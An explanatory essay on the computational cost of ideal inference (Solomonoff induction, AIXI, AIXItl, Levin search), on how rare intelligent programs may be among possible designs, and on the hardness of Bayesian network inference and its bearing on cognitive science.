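# Computational tractability of ideal inference and how rare intelligence is among possible designs

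## The question and the concepts it rests on

Ideal inference is prediction that weighs every hypothesis by a prior (a degree of belief held before the evidence comes in) and updates exactly on the evidence, however much computation that takes. The best-known complete mathematical versions are Solomonoff induction, in which the hypotheses are all computer programs and shorter programs get more prior weight, and AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, which uses Solomonoff's predictions to plan its actions. No feasible computer can run either. Any brain or machine that learns well in practice must use a method that needs less computation. People disagree about whether programs that are both intelligent and fast are common among possible programs or so rare that finding one would take extraordinary luck.

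In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Hutter took seriously the possibility that intelligence "could be something complicated". He wrote that evolution might have used its enormous computing power to store hard-won information in human genes, and that a short algorithm, however clever, might develop towards intelligence too slowly. *Computation complexity of AGI design*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, argues that building intelligence from scratch may well be intractable and that evolution produced it only by luck.

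### The argument

In numbered steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Ideal inference is intractable: no feasible computer can carry it out.
2. A mind that runs on feasible hardware must therefore approximate it.
3. Good approximations are a small part of all possible programs.
4. A blind search, which tries candidates with no information about where the good ones lie, therefore seldom finds one.
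5. So intelligence arises seldom, whether by evolution or by design.

These steps differ considerably in strength. Step 2 follows from step 1 if intelligence is fundamentally an approximation to ideal inference, which is a substantial assumption. Step 3 is a new claim, since the earlier steps don't involve counting programs. Step 4 depends on the word "blind", and how blind evolution is remains an open question. Step 5 makes two further inferences. It extends a claim about blind search to engineers, who can reason about what they are looking for, and it concludes that success is rare because each search seldom succeeds, although rarity also depends on how many searches take place.

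### Hard to run, rare, hard to find

The argument contains three separate claims: that ideal inference is hard to run, that good designs are rare, and that good designs are hard to find. They are easy to confuse, so an everyday example of each difference may help.

An ideal method can be too hard to run even when good approximations to it are common. Suppose a statistician wants the exact average height of a country's fifty million adults. Measuring everybody would be too expensive. But if heights have a standard deviation of about ten centimetres, the average of a random sample of a thousand people typically misses the true figure by about a third of a centimetre, and more than 99% of possible samples of that size come within one centimetre.

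A bicycle lock with four dials of ten digits has 10,000 combinations, and only one opens it. A thief who tries them blindly needs about 5,000 attempts on average. If the lock is badly made and each dial clicks faintly at its correct digit, the thief can set the dials one at a time and needs at most 40. The right combination is equally rare in both locks, but in the second the thief can tell when a single dial is correct. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) argue in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that the difficulty of searching for algorithms for intelligence likewise depends on unknown facts about the space of possible algorithms, such as how far it favours hill-climbing (improvement by small steps that each help).

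Things can also be common but hard to find because testing them is slow. Perhaps a third of the oak seedlings in a nursery will make sound timber, but a forester has to wait most of a century to learn which ones. If a share p of candidates is good and each test takes time c, a search by independent random draws takes c/p on average. Rarity lowers p and slow testing raises c, and either one lengthens the search. The formula doesn't apply to a lock that clicks, because the thief learns something from each attempt that helps with the next.

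### Running time and hard problems

A program is a finite list of instructions that can be written as a string of 0s and 1s. There are 2^k strings of k bits, so "a share of all possible programs" has a meaning once we fix a programming language and a way to weight programs of different lengths. A program's running time is the number of elementary steps it takes, as a function of the size n of its input.

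In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) argues at length that how fast a computer can solve a problem matters to philosophy as well as engineering, including to the problem of induction. The main distinction is between polynomial running times, which grow like n^2 or n^3 for an input of size n, and exponential ones, which grow like 2^n, so that each extra unit of input doubles the work. A problem is tractable if some program solves it in polynomial time. At a billion steps a second and n = 100, a program that takes n^2 steps finishes in a hundred-thousandth of a second, while one that takes 2^n steps needs about 40 trillion years. The two thieves differ in the same way. With n dials, the blind thief faces 10^n combinations, and the one who listens for clicks faces about 10n settings.

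For many problems, a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but no one knows a quick way to find one. Sudoku on grids of growing size is the usual example. NP is the class of problems whose answers can be checked quickly, P is the class of problems whose answers can be found quickly, and a problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has proved that NP-hard problems have no fast method. The question was still open in late November 2026, and most computer scientists expected P and NP to differ, as Basu and Sabin reported in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (2026). A few days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson noted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that this counterpart had been a "warmup" to the main problem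 since the late 1970s. Calling an NP-hard problem intractable therefore relies on a conjecture, though a very well supported one.

NP-hardness also describes only the worst case, the hardest inputs of each size. Packing boxes into as few vans as possible is NP-hard, and no known fast method can handle some collections of boxes, but the contents of an ordinary house are seldom such a collection. Average-case hardness is a stronger property, which means that the problem is hard on typical inputs drawn from a stated distribution. Cryptographers need this property because a cipher that protected only a few contrived keys would be worthless. A mind needs to handle the inputs its world supplies, and a worst-case theorem doesn't establish whether those are hard.

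Growth rates are also a poor guide to running time at any particular input size. A program that takes 2^n steps is quick at n = 20, where it needs about a million. One that takes n^100 steps runs in polynomial time, but at n = 10 it already needs 10^100 steps, far too many to carry out.

### Kolmogorov and Levin complexity

Programs can also be measured by their length. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, with no limit on running time. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (Lu and Oliveira, 2022) gives the example of a forty-bit string whose first twenty bits alternate between 1 and 0. A very short program can print an alternating run of enormous length. A typical random string has no description much shorter than itself, because there are too few short programs to go around. Fewer than 2^(n−k) programs are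 shorter than n−k bits, and each outputs at most one string, so fewer than one in 2^k of the n-bit strings has a program more than k bits shorter than itself. For k = 10, that is fewer than one in a thousand.

A short program may be very slow. A Sudoku solver that tries every way of filling the grid takes a few lines of code and, on a large grid, longer than the age of the universe. Leonid Levin's measure charges for both costs. The Levin complexity of a string x is the smallest value, over all programs that output x, of program length plus the logarithm of running time:

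Kt(x) = min { L + log₂ t : some program of L bits outputs x in t steps }

Adding one bit to a program therefore raises its score as much as doubling its running time. A 100-bit program that needs 2^30 steps (about a billion) and a 120-bit program that needs 2^10 steps both score 130.

The logarithm makes sense in terms of search. Suppose someone who can recognise x looks for it by running every program of L bits for t steps each. There are 2^L such programs, so the total work is 2^L × t steps, which is 2^(L + log₂ t). Levin complexity is therefore roughly the logarithm of the time it would take to find x by trying all programs in a sensible order. This makes it the natural measure for anyone who suspects that intelligent programs are hard to find.

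It also gives an exact example of something common that is hard to find. About one in 700 1,000-bit numbers is prime, but Lu and Oliveira report that the fastest known method for computing an n-bit prime without randomness takes about 2^(n/2) steps, or 2^500 for 1,000 bits. A faster method would prove that some primes of each size have lower Levin complexity than anyone has yet shown. Random guessing makes the task easy, since picking and testing 1,000-bit numbers takes about 700 tries on average to find a prime. Each test is fast. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) recounts how three researchers in Kanpur proved in 2002 that primality testing is in P. A claim that something is hard to find therefore always needs to specify the search method.

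### Hard and Non-hard Intelligence

Shulman and Bostrom asked whether the evolution of human intelligence is good evidence that engineers can build something equally intelligent. They described two scenarios. In Non-hard Intelligence, there are many simple, easily discoverable algorithms for intelligence, and a smooth path of small improvements leads from the most primitive nervous systems to human-level brains. Most planets with life then also produce human-level intelligence. In Hard Intelligence, workable algorithms are rare, no smooth path leads to them, and evolution finds one on only 1 in 10^1000 planets with life.

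The figure of one in 10^1000 is an illustration of extreme difficulty, not a measurement. If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe were a planet with life, the expected number with human-level intelligence would be 10^−920. Odds this small are quite ordinary for programs, though. The chance of typing one particular 415-byte file at random is about one in 10^1000, the same as the chance of calling about 3,320 coin tosses correctly.

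Each scenario combines a claim about how rare workable algorithms are with a claim about the paths that lead to them, and either claim can be true without the other. Workable algorithms might be a vanishingly small share of all programs and still lie at the end of a smooth path, like the combination of the clicking lock. The two scenarios are best read as the ends of a range.

In the Non-hard case, blind evolution produced intelligence without special luck, so creating it is probably not beyond engineers, although Shulman and Bostrom insist that this inference needs support of its own. In the Hard case, anyone trying to evolve intelligence inside a computer would have to simulate vast numbers of planets to get it reliably. Engineers with enough insight might still succeed, but the grounds for optimism would have to come from what engineers can do rather than from the history of life.

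### The intelligibility of intelligence

Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010), in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, define the "intelligibility of intelligence" as the extent to which efficient algorithms for general intelligence follow from simple general principles, as results do in physics, rather than being a collection of solutions to special cases. They cite the AI pioneer John McCarthy for the general-principles view and the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby for the special-cases view. McCarthy joked that human-level AI might need 1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and 0.3 of a Manhattan Project, while Cosmides and Tooby compared the mind to a Swiss army knife. The paper's example of an unintelligible subject is the Manhattan phone book, because no simple edit to its first half produces the thousands of numbers in the second. In the terms above, the phone book has high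 Kolmogorov complexity.

Their definition depends heavily on the word "efficient". Some general-purpose learning algorithms fit in 100 lines of Python and would predict any computable source well if given infinite computing power. As Salamon and colleagues say, that leaves open whether anything similarly general can run on realistic hardware and, if so, whether it would be simple.

They argue that the answer affects how AI arrives. If intelligence is highly intelligible, human-level AI should come through a conceptual breakthrough, and so without much warning. Neuroscience would lead to brain-inspired machines before whole brain emulation (copying a particular brain in software), because researchers would understand why the brain works before they could duplicate one. AI systems past the human level would be much better than people at designing still better algorithms, so progress might become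 sudden at that point. People might also understand such systems well enough to build transparent and demonstrably safe ones. If intelligence is instead a collection of special cases, AI should come gradually, through black-box methods and heuristics copied from the brain, and it should be too complicated for proofs of safety or control in advance.

Whether intelligence is intelligible is a separate question from whether it is Non-hard. A mind built like a Swiss army knife, from many specialized tools, may evolve easily if each tool is useful as soon as it appears. Evolution would then produce it on most planets, but engineers who did not copy the result would have to make many separate inventions. If intelligence instead rests on a simple principle, there may be no similar design that works even half as well. Evolution would then almost never find the principle, though a theorist might still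 work it out on paper.

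## Ideal inference and what it costs to run

Step 1 of the argument, that no feasible computer can carry out ideal inference, is true. No computer of any size can run Solomonoff induction or AIXI exactly, which is a stronger result than the step needs. A computer could in principle run cut-down versions. These are far too slow for any real machine, but they make it fairly easy to see where the computational demands come from.

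### Solomonoff induction

Suppose a computer receives a string of 0s and 1s, one at a time, and before each bit it must output the probability that the bit will be a 1. Solomonoff's method starts from a universal computer, which can run any program, and a fair coin. If we flip the coin repeatedly and feed the results to the computer as its program, any particular program of L bits comes up with probability 2^(−L). A 10-bit program turns up about once in a thousand tries and a 20-bit program about once in a million. That probability is the program's prior weight. The prior probability of a string x, as Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, defines it, is the chance that the computer's output begins with x:

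M(x) = Σ 2^(−L(p)), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x

Here L(p) is the length of p, and the sum leaves out any program that consists of another program in the sum followed by extra bits.

The probability that a 1 comes next is then M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is the string x followed by a 1. Each new bit eliminates the programs that predicted the other bit, and the remaining programs keep their relative weights. Suppose for simplicity that only two programs remain after the string 01010101. The first is 20 bits long and alternates forever. The second is 27 bits long and prints those eight bits, then only 1s. The first has 2^7 = 128 times the weight of the second, so the next bit is a 0 with probability 128/129, or about 99.2%. If the next bit is a 1, only the second program remains.

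Hypotheses can also be probabilistic, such as the hypothesis that a coin lands heads 70% of the time. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, describes the general method as a mixture of predictors. Each predictor has a weight, and the forecast is the weighted average of their predictions. After each bit, the method multiplies every predictor's weight by the probability it gave the bit that occurred, then rescales the weights to add up to one. A predictor that gave the bit 90% has its weight grow ninefold relative to one that gave it 10%.

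The guarantee holds because the probability the mixture gives to any data is a sum, in which each member's term is its starting weight times the probability it gives to that data. The mixture's probability is therefore at least as large as any one member's term. If we define a predictor's loss as the sum of −log₂ of the probability it gave to each bit that occurred, the mixture's loss exceeds any member's loss by at most −log₂ of that member's starting weight. For a member with weight 2^(−100), the excess is at most 100 bits on any sequence of any length.

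Solomonoff proved a related bound on how fast the predictions approach the true probabilities. If a computable source μ generates the data, then, up to an additive constant,

Σ E[(predicted probability − true probability)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ)

where the sum runs over all predictions, E is the average over the data that the source might produce, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes the source's probabilities. For a source with a 1,000-bit program the right-hand side is about 347. The method can therefore be expected to miss the true probability by more than 0.1 on at most about 35,000 occasions, even if the sequence never ends.

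The bound assumes that the source is computable, and Sterkenburg points out that this claim about nature is hard to evaluate. The bound also depends on the choice of universal computer. Switching to another changes program lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two. But that number can be as large as we like, so a suitable choice of computer can make any particular string look simple or complex.

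### AIXI and the Legg–Hutter measure

AIXI adds actions. In each cycle k the agent takes an action y_k and receives a percept x_k, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward r_k. The agent tries to maximise its total reward up to some final cycle m. Hutter's rule for choosing the action is

y_k = argmax(y_k) Σ(x_k) max(y_k+1) Σ(x_k+1) … max(y_m) Σ(x_m) (r_k + … + r_m) × ξ

where ξ is the probability of the whole history, past and future, under Solomonoff's prior extended to environments that respond to actions. The rule describes a tree of possible futures. At each percept the agent averages over what might happen, and at each action it assumes that it will choose the best option available at that point.

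Evaluating the tree takes a lot of computation even if ξ is given. With two possible actions and two possible percepts, looking 20 cycles ahead means evaluating 4^20 futures, about a trillion. With ten of each, it means evaluating 10^40. Legg and Hutter (2007) give two reasons in *Universal Intelligence* why nobody can run AIXI. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, and even if it weren't, calculating the expected rewards accurately would be infeasible.

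Legg and Hutter also turned the theory into a definition of intelligence. An agent π scores

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

where V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ, and no environment pays out more than 1 in total. Performance in simple environments counts for most. Deep Blue, the chess computer, scores below a basic learner that keeps a table of which action has paid best after each observation, because Deep Blue can do nothing outside chess. AIXI gets the highest possible score, which is no surprise, since Legg and Hutter derived the measure from AIXI's own equations. They were less sure about people. Much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, and they thought it possible that a person would not score much higher than some machine learning algorithms.

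This formula leaves out computing time, a large omission that Hutter illustrates with RSA, a widely used cipher. Decrypting an RSA message is easy for AIXI, because a short program can do it and there is very little to learn. But the program is extremely slow, because it has to factor a very large number. AIXI needs little data, and the theory is simple because it treats the amount of data needed separately from the amount of computation.

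### Why no computer can run the ideal

Computing M(x) exactly requires knowing which programs will ever output x. A program that has run for a billion steps without printing anything may print a bit on the next step, or never. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can settle such questions in general. Suppose a program H could correctly report whether any given program eventually stops. We could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, loops forever if H reports that D stops, and stops if H reports that D loops. H would be wrong about D, so no such H exists.

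An ordinary computer can still approach M(x) from below. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, Leike and Hutter (2015) describe a method that runs all programs in parallel and adds 2^(−L) to a running total whenever a program of L bits has finished printing x. The total never falls and eventually comes as close to M(x) as we like, but nobody can tell how close it is at any given time. A prediction is the ratio of two such totals, and since both are still rising, the ratio can move either way, so the current estimate of a prediction isn't even a lower bound.

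No computable definition can be equally general, because every computable predictor fails to learn some computable sequences. Hilary Putnam showed this in 1963, in a critique of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. Sterkenburg gives a short version of the argument. For any computable predictor, we can construct a sequence by running the predictor at each step and choosing a bit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half, so it never learns the sequence.

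Generating the sequence that defeats the predictor requires running the predictor at every step, so the source is at least as slow as the predictor. Putnam's argument therefore doesn't rule out a predictor that succeeds on every source that runs much faster than it does. Whether an efficient predictor of this kind can exist depends partly on cryptography.

Levin's rigorous version of Solomonoff's theory only partly avoids the problem. It widens the class of hypotheses to everything that a computer can approach from below, and this wider class contains its own universal mixture, which the class of computable sources does not. But Sterkenburg shows that a computer cannot approach the mixture's predictions from below. Suppose it could. We could then supply 1s until the rising estimate for another 1 passes one half, which must happen eventually because an endless run of 1s is computable, then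 supply a 0, and repeat. The resulting sequence is computable, so the predictions should converge on it, but they never do, because the predictor gives better than even odds to a 1 just before every 0.

Mathematicians rank uncomputable problems in the arithmetical hierarchy. Each level contains the problems a computer could solve with an oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any program at the level below will halt. The highest level that an ordinary computer can approach is called limit computable. At this level, a program can produce estimates that converge on the right answer, but it never indicates how close they are. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) places AIXI and the predictor in the hierarchy as follows.

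| Quantity | Position in the hierarchy | What an ordinary computer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's prior M(x) | Σ₁, not computable | Approach it from below |
| Solomonoff's predictions | Δ₂ (limit computable), neither Σ₁ nor Π₁ | Converge on them, but not from one side |
| AIXI with an infinite horizon, as first defined | Π₂-hard, at most Δ₄ | Not even converge |
| AIXI with a revised value function, to within a margin ε of the best expected reward | Δ₂ (limit computable) | Converge |

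AIXI ranks above the predictor for two reasons. The first is that finding out whether two actions have exactly equal value is not trivial, even though either could be chosen if they do. Accepting any action within ε of the best removes this problem. The second is that Hutter's original formula for an infinite future assumes that the agent survives forever. Leike and Hutter replace it with a formula that builds up the value one cycle at a time. With an infinite horizon, they need both the ε tolerance and the new formula.

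They argue that an ideal must at least be limit computable to be of any use as a guide to practical research. Sterkenburg doubts that limit computability helps much, because anyone who uses such a method has to stop at some point and act on the current estimate. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no computable rule does, nobody can carry out the method.

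He also questions whether Solomonoff induction can serve as a gold standard for real learning systems to approximate. For any computable predictor, we can choose a universal computer and a set of finite limits so that the predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction. Step 2 of the argument is that a feasible mind must approximate the ideal, but in Sterkenburg's sense every computable predictor does that, including the useless ones. Calling good approximations rare therefore requires a separate standard for how good an approximation is.

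### Time-bounded induction

The obvious remedy, which Hutter describes, is to limit the mixture to hypotheses of at most l bits that run within t steps. A computer can evaluate this mixture by running every candidate, which takes about 2^l × t steps, times a modest factor that depends on the length of the data and the number of possible percepts. The full theory's guarantee still holds for every predictor within the limits, so the mixture's total log loss, in bits, exceeds the predictor's by at most −log₂ of the predictor's starting weight. There is no guarantee for sources outside the limits.

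One way to limit the computation is to run only programs of up to 100 bits, for a million steps each. If no program is the beginning of another, there are at most 2^100 of them, or about 1.3 × 10^30. A single prediction then takes about 10^36 steps. A machine that performs 10^18 steps a second, roughly the rate at which the largest supercomputers do arithmetic, would need about 40 billion years, or three times the age of the universe. It could save work on later predictions by storing the state of each program and discarding those that had already failed, but the first prediction would take just as long, and the machine would need room for about 10^30 states.

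A hundred bits is also very little, about twelve characters of ordinary text. Each further character multiplies the work by 256, so extending the search to the 415-byte files mentioned earlier would require running about 10^1000 programs. Raising the time limit adds far less work, since letting every program run a thousand times longer increases the work about as much as allowing ten more bits.

Almost all of this computation comes from including every program, rather than from updating exactly. With only a thousand hypotheses and the same limit of a million steps each, the calculation takes a billion steps, which an ordinary laptop can do in about a second.

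### AIXItl

Hutter first tried putting the time-bounded mixture into AIXI's planning rule. The resulting agent takes about 2^l times as long as a brute-force planner that already knows the environment. It is guaranteed to do as well as such planners, but this is a weak guarantee. In chess, a brute-force planner searches every line of play within the time allowed, and Hutter notes that such programs play very poorly.

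AIXItl instead runs complete agent programs and takes the action recommended by the best one. Identifying the best one is difficult because a bad program could overrate its own action. Hutter therefore requires each program to output an estimate of its own future reward along with its action, and admits only programs that provably never overestimate that reward. The procedure has two stages.

1. Before acting, AIXItl writes out every string of l_P bits and checks whether it is a valid proof that some program never overrates itself. It keeps the programs that pass, provided they are no longer than l bits.
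2. In each cycle, it runs all the remaining programs for up to t steps, finds the one with the highest estimate, and takes that program's action.

Hutter's effective standard of intelligence compares these justified estimates. By that standard, AIXItl is at least as intelligent as any program that is at most l bits long, runs within t steps per cycle and has a proof of the required length. If any such program can match a human and justify its choices, AIXItl can match a human too.

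The running time per cycle is of the order of 2^l × t, as in time-bounded induction. The preparatory first stage takes far longer, about l_P² × 2^(l_P) steps. The proof length l_P is normally much larger than l, because a proof about a program has to contain both the program's specification and the reasoning about it. With proofs of 1,000 bits, this stage takes around 10^307 steps. Hutter acknowledges several gaps in the guarantee. A program may behave well but have no short proof that it never overrates itself, or it may compute good actions quickly but take far too long to justify them. AIXItl can also switch programs from one cycle to the next, so each program must be able to continue a strategy that another one began, which Hutter compares to taking over a stranger's chess game halfway through.

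### Levin search and Hutter's fastest algorithm

Some problems don't require proofs, because a computer can test an answer directly. Levin described a universal search for these problems in 1973. It is a practical form of the brute-force search behind Levin complexity. It runs all programs side by side, gives each program of L bits a fraction 2^(−L) of the total time, and tests every candidate answer. If some program of L bits finds and checks a correct answer in t steps, the search succeeds within about 2^L × t steps in total.

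The factor 2^L doesn't grow with the size of the problem, so on large inputs Levin search is as fast as the best possible program, up to a constant. If P equals NP, then Levin search, which dates from 1973, already solves every solvable Sudoku in polynomial time. But the constant can be enormous. If the best solver is 1,000 bits long and takes a second, Levin search is only guaranteed to finish within about 10^301 seconds. It also needs a quick way to check whether an answer is correct, which is possible for a completed Sudoku grid but not for a weather forecast at the time people need it.

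In 2002 Hutter published what he called the fastest and shortest algorithm for all well-defined problems. It requires an exact specification of the problem, in the form of a program that would give the right answer given unlimited time, but it doesn't require a quick test for answers. The algorithm searches all possible proofs for faster programs that provably give the same output as the specification and have a provable limit on their running time. Meanwhile, it runs whichever program currently has the best limit for the given input. Its total running time is at most five times the proven limit of the best such program, plus the time needed to compute the time limits (multiplied by a large constant) and a fixed amount of time to find the proof.

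A factor of five is small compared with Levin's, which may be 10^30 or more. Hutter achieved it by moving the exponential part of the running time into the additive term, which grows roughly as 2 to the power of the length of the proof. For a 1,000-bit proof, that is again more than 10^301 steps. An additive constant becomes negligible as inputs grow without limit, but on any input anyone will ever supply, the algorithm would still be looking through proofs.

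The second restriction, which matters more for whether minds are rare, is that a program qualifies only if it provably computes exactly the same function as the specification. If we specify time-bounded induction, Hutter's algorithm will eventually use any provably equivalent shortcut, but it will never use a program that gives nearly the same predictions in a millionth of the time, which is the kind a brain or a practical machine would need.

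All of these methods are simple to write down. AIXItl, the most elaborate agent among them, needs only a universal computer, a proof checker and three numbers for its limits. By Hutter's theorem, its length is on the order of log(l × t × l_P), so raising the time limit from a million steps to a billion adds about ten bits to the program and makes every cycle a thousand times longer. Even Levin complexity, which counts running time, adds only about 120 bits for the 10^36 steps of the 100-bit example. These programs are very short but far too slow to be practical, so the share of programs that count as intelligent depends heavily on how long we let them run.

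## Hard cases in Bayesian inference and what approximation can do

A doctor diagnosing a patient considers a short list of diseases and already knows a good deal about which symptoms each one causes. Exact updating on a fixed, finite model like this takes far less computation than time-bounded induction, but both exact and approximate updating can still be intractable.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables with arrows between them, in which no path of arrows leads back to its start. As Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, defines it, each variable also has a table with the probability of each of its values, given the values of its parents (the variables whose arrows point to it). Multiplying one entry from each table gives the probability of any complete state of the world:

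Pr(x₁, …, xₙ) = Pr(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × Pr(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Inference means computing the probability of some variables given the observed values of others, such as the probability of influenza given a fever and a cough.

*Towards Common-Sense Reasoning via Conditional Simulation* (Freer, Roy and Tenenbaum, 2012) uses a model of 11 diseases and 7 symptoms, each present or absent. A complete probability table for these 18 variables needs 2^18 − 1 = 262,143 probabilities. The model needs only 95: 11 for how common each disease is, 7 for how often each symptom appears without any of the diseases, and 77 for how often each disease causes each symptom. The reduction comes mostly from conditional independence, which here means that once we know which diseases a patient has, learning about one symptom doesn't help us predict the others.

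### Why exact inference is NP-hard

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. The proof works because a network can encode a satisfiability problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Take the formula

(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C)

We can turn it into a network in three steps.

1. Make A, B and C variables with no parents, each true with probability 1/2.
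2. Add a variable for each bracket, with arrows from the letters in it. Its table makes it true with probability 1 if the bracket holds and 0 if it doesn't.
3. Add a final variable that is true exactly when all the bracket variables are true.

Two of the eight possible assignments satisfy the formula, so the final variable is true with probability 1/4. In general, its probability is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2^n, which is above zero exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast method for exact inference would therefore solve every satisfiability problem, and with it every problem in NP. (With 50 brackets, the table for the final variable would need 2^50 rows, so a practical encoding uses a chain of variables that combines the brackets two at a time.)

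### Why approximate inference is NP-hard too

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating the answer is also NP-hard, whether the estimate must be within a fixed factor of the true probability or within a fixed distance of it.

The first case follows from the same encoding. If the formula has no solution, the true probability is zero, so any estimate within a fixed factor of it must also be zero. If the formula has a solution, the estimate must be positive. An estimate within any fixed factor, however large, therefore shows whether the formula has a solution.

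For the second case, the textbook chapter *Reasoning with Uncertainty* gives the threshold as an error of 0.5. Always answering 0.5 guarantees an error of at most 0.5, and guaranteeing a smaller error is NP-hard. Suppose we had a fast method whose error was always below 0.5. We take as evidence that the final variable is true and ask for the probability of A. If the estimate is above 0.5, the true probability is above zero, so some solution has A true, and we fix A as true. Otherwise some solution has A false, and we fix A as false. We add this value to the evidence and repeat for B, and so on. After one query per letter we have a complete assignment, which satisfies the formula if any assignment does, and we can check it quickly.

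Inference remains hard even with randomness. Freer and colleagues describe the simplest sampling method, which simulates the model repeatedly until a result matches the evidence. For example, drawing random numbers from 1 to 180 until one is divisible by 2, 3 and 5 takes 30 tries on average, since six of the 180 qualify. If only one state in 2^40 matches the evidence, the method needs about 10^12 tries. Better sampling methods exist, but Huggins reports that a fast method guaranteed to work on every network would give every problem in NP a fast randomised solution, which few theorists expect.

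The encoding relies on probabilities of exactly 0 and 1. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, limit the hardness result to networks with extreme probabilities and give a fast randomised approximation for networks without them. Huggins concludes that determinism is what makes inference hard. Noise in the world can make inference easier, though many noisy observations can together amount to a nearly certain one, which brings the hard cases back. Freer and colleagues note that updating on an exact measurement of a continuous quantity is uncomputable in general, but becomes computable if the measurement contains certain kinds of independent noise.

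The difficulty of inference also depends on the question being asked. Abdelbar, Hedetniemi and Hedetniemi show in *Complexity of approximating MAPs for belief networks with bounded probabilities* that finding or approximating the single most probable explanation of the evidence remains NP-hard even when extreme probabilities are excluded.

### Treewidth and fixed-parameter tractability

Some networks allow fast exact inference because of their shape. In a chain of 40 yes-or-no variables, each of which depends only on the one before, we can calculate the probabilities for the second variable from those for the first, then the third from the second, and so on, in 39 short steps. Adding up the probabilities of all the histories that lead to a given final value would instead mean adding 2^39 terms.

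Treewidth measures how far a network departs from this shape. First we link any two variables that share a child and ignore the direction of the arrows. Then we sort the variables into overlapping groups and arrange the groups in a tree. Any two linked variables must appear together in at least one group, and the groups containing a given variable must form a connected part of the tree. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group, in the arrangement that makes that group as small as possible. A chain has treewidth 1. The standard algorithm works through the tree, passing between neighbouring groups a summary of only the variables they share. Its running time is exponential in the treewidth but linear in the size of the network.

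A complete table of joint probabilities for the same 40 yes-or-no variables has 2^40 entries, about 10^12. But if the variables form a network of treewidth 3, each has at most three parents, so its own table has at most eight rows and the whole network needs at most 320 numbers. The algorithm needs at most 37 groups of four variables, with 16 entries each, or 592 entries in all.

But small tables don't guarantee a small treewidth. In a square grid of 100 by 100 variables, where each depends on its neighbours to the left and above, no table has more than four rows. The network needs fewer than 40,000 numbers, but its treewidth is at least 100, so the algorithm would have to fill a table with more than 10^30 entries. Networks with few arrows don't typically have a small treewidth either. *Phase Transition of Tractability in Constraint Satisfaction and Bayesian Network Inference* (2012) shows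 that random networks stop having bounded treewidth while they are still sparse.

An algorithm of this kind makes a problem fixed-parameter tractable. *The Complexity of Bayesian Network Learning* (2026) defines this as being solvable in time f(k) × n^c, where n is the size of the input, k measures some other feature of the input, c is a constant and f can be any computable function, including an exponential one. Any faster-than-polynomial growth then comes only from k. With k = 10 and n = 1,000, an algorithm that takes 2^k × n steps needs about a million, while one that takes n^k steps needs 10^30.

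Low treewidth is nearly necessary, as well as sufficient, for efficient inference. In *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2010), Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can handle arbitrary networks of unbounded treewidth if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. This hypothesis, that satisfiability problems take exponential time in the worst case, is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. They allow that some other structural property may make particular classes of network easy.

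### The tractable cognition thesis

Many theories in cognitive science describe people as Bayesian reasoners in vision, language and social life. If these theories require the mind to solve NP-hard problems, they seem to describe something a brain can't do. In *The Tractable Cognition Thesis*, van Rooij (2008) develops the idea that computational tractability constrains human cognitive capacities, so psychologists can reject a theory whose computations are intractable. One version of the thesis counts only polynomial-time computations as tractable. Van Rooij prefers a version that requires only fixed-parameter tractability, with parameters that are small in the situations people face.

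Bayesian modellers often reply that the mind only approximates the ideal. *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, 2011) argues that approximation by itself doesn't make an intractable theory tractable. For example, finding the most probable explanation is NP-hard, and so is finding one that is nearly as probable. It is even NP-hard to find an explanation whose probability is at least q, for any fixed q between 0 and 1. *Tree-Width and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2015) considers four senses of "approximate", including finding an explanation that resembles the best one and finding one that ranks close to it, and argues that all four are intractable in general.

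Kwisthout and colleagues accept that approximation algorithms often run quickly and perform well in practice, but argue that the algorithms do so only on inputs for which the task was tractable anyway. A theory should therefore specify which inputs the mind handles. If the relevant networks have low treewidth, for instance, even exact inference is fast.

Heuristics (rules of thumb) face a similar objection. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham call it dysfunctional to explain how people compute an intractable function by saying that they use heuristics. They recommend revising the theory of what people compute. This seems right, because a fast heuristic that was always correct would contradict the hardness result, and one that is sometimes wrong computes a different function, which the theory should then describe.

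An intractable theory may need only a small revision, though. Van Rooij (2015), in *How the curse of intractability can be cognitive science's blessing*, points out that it may be an overgeneralisation, correct for every input people handle and wrong only in extending to others. She also notes that intractability isn't peculiar to Bayesian theories. Researchers have also found it in logical, connectionist and heuristic theories that are general enough.

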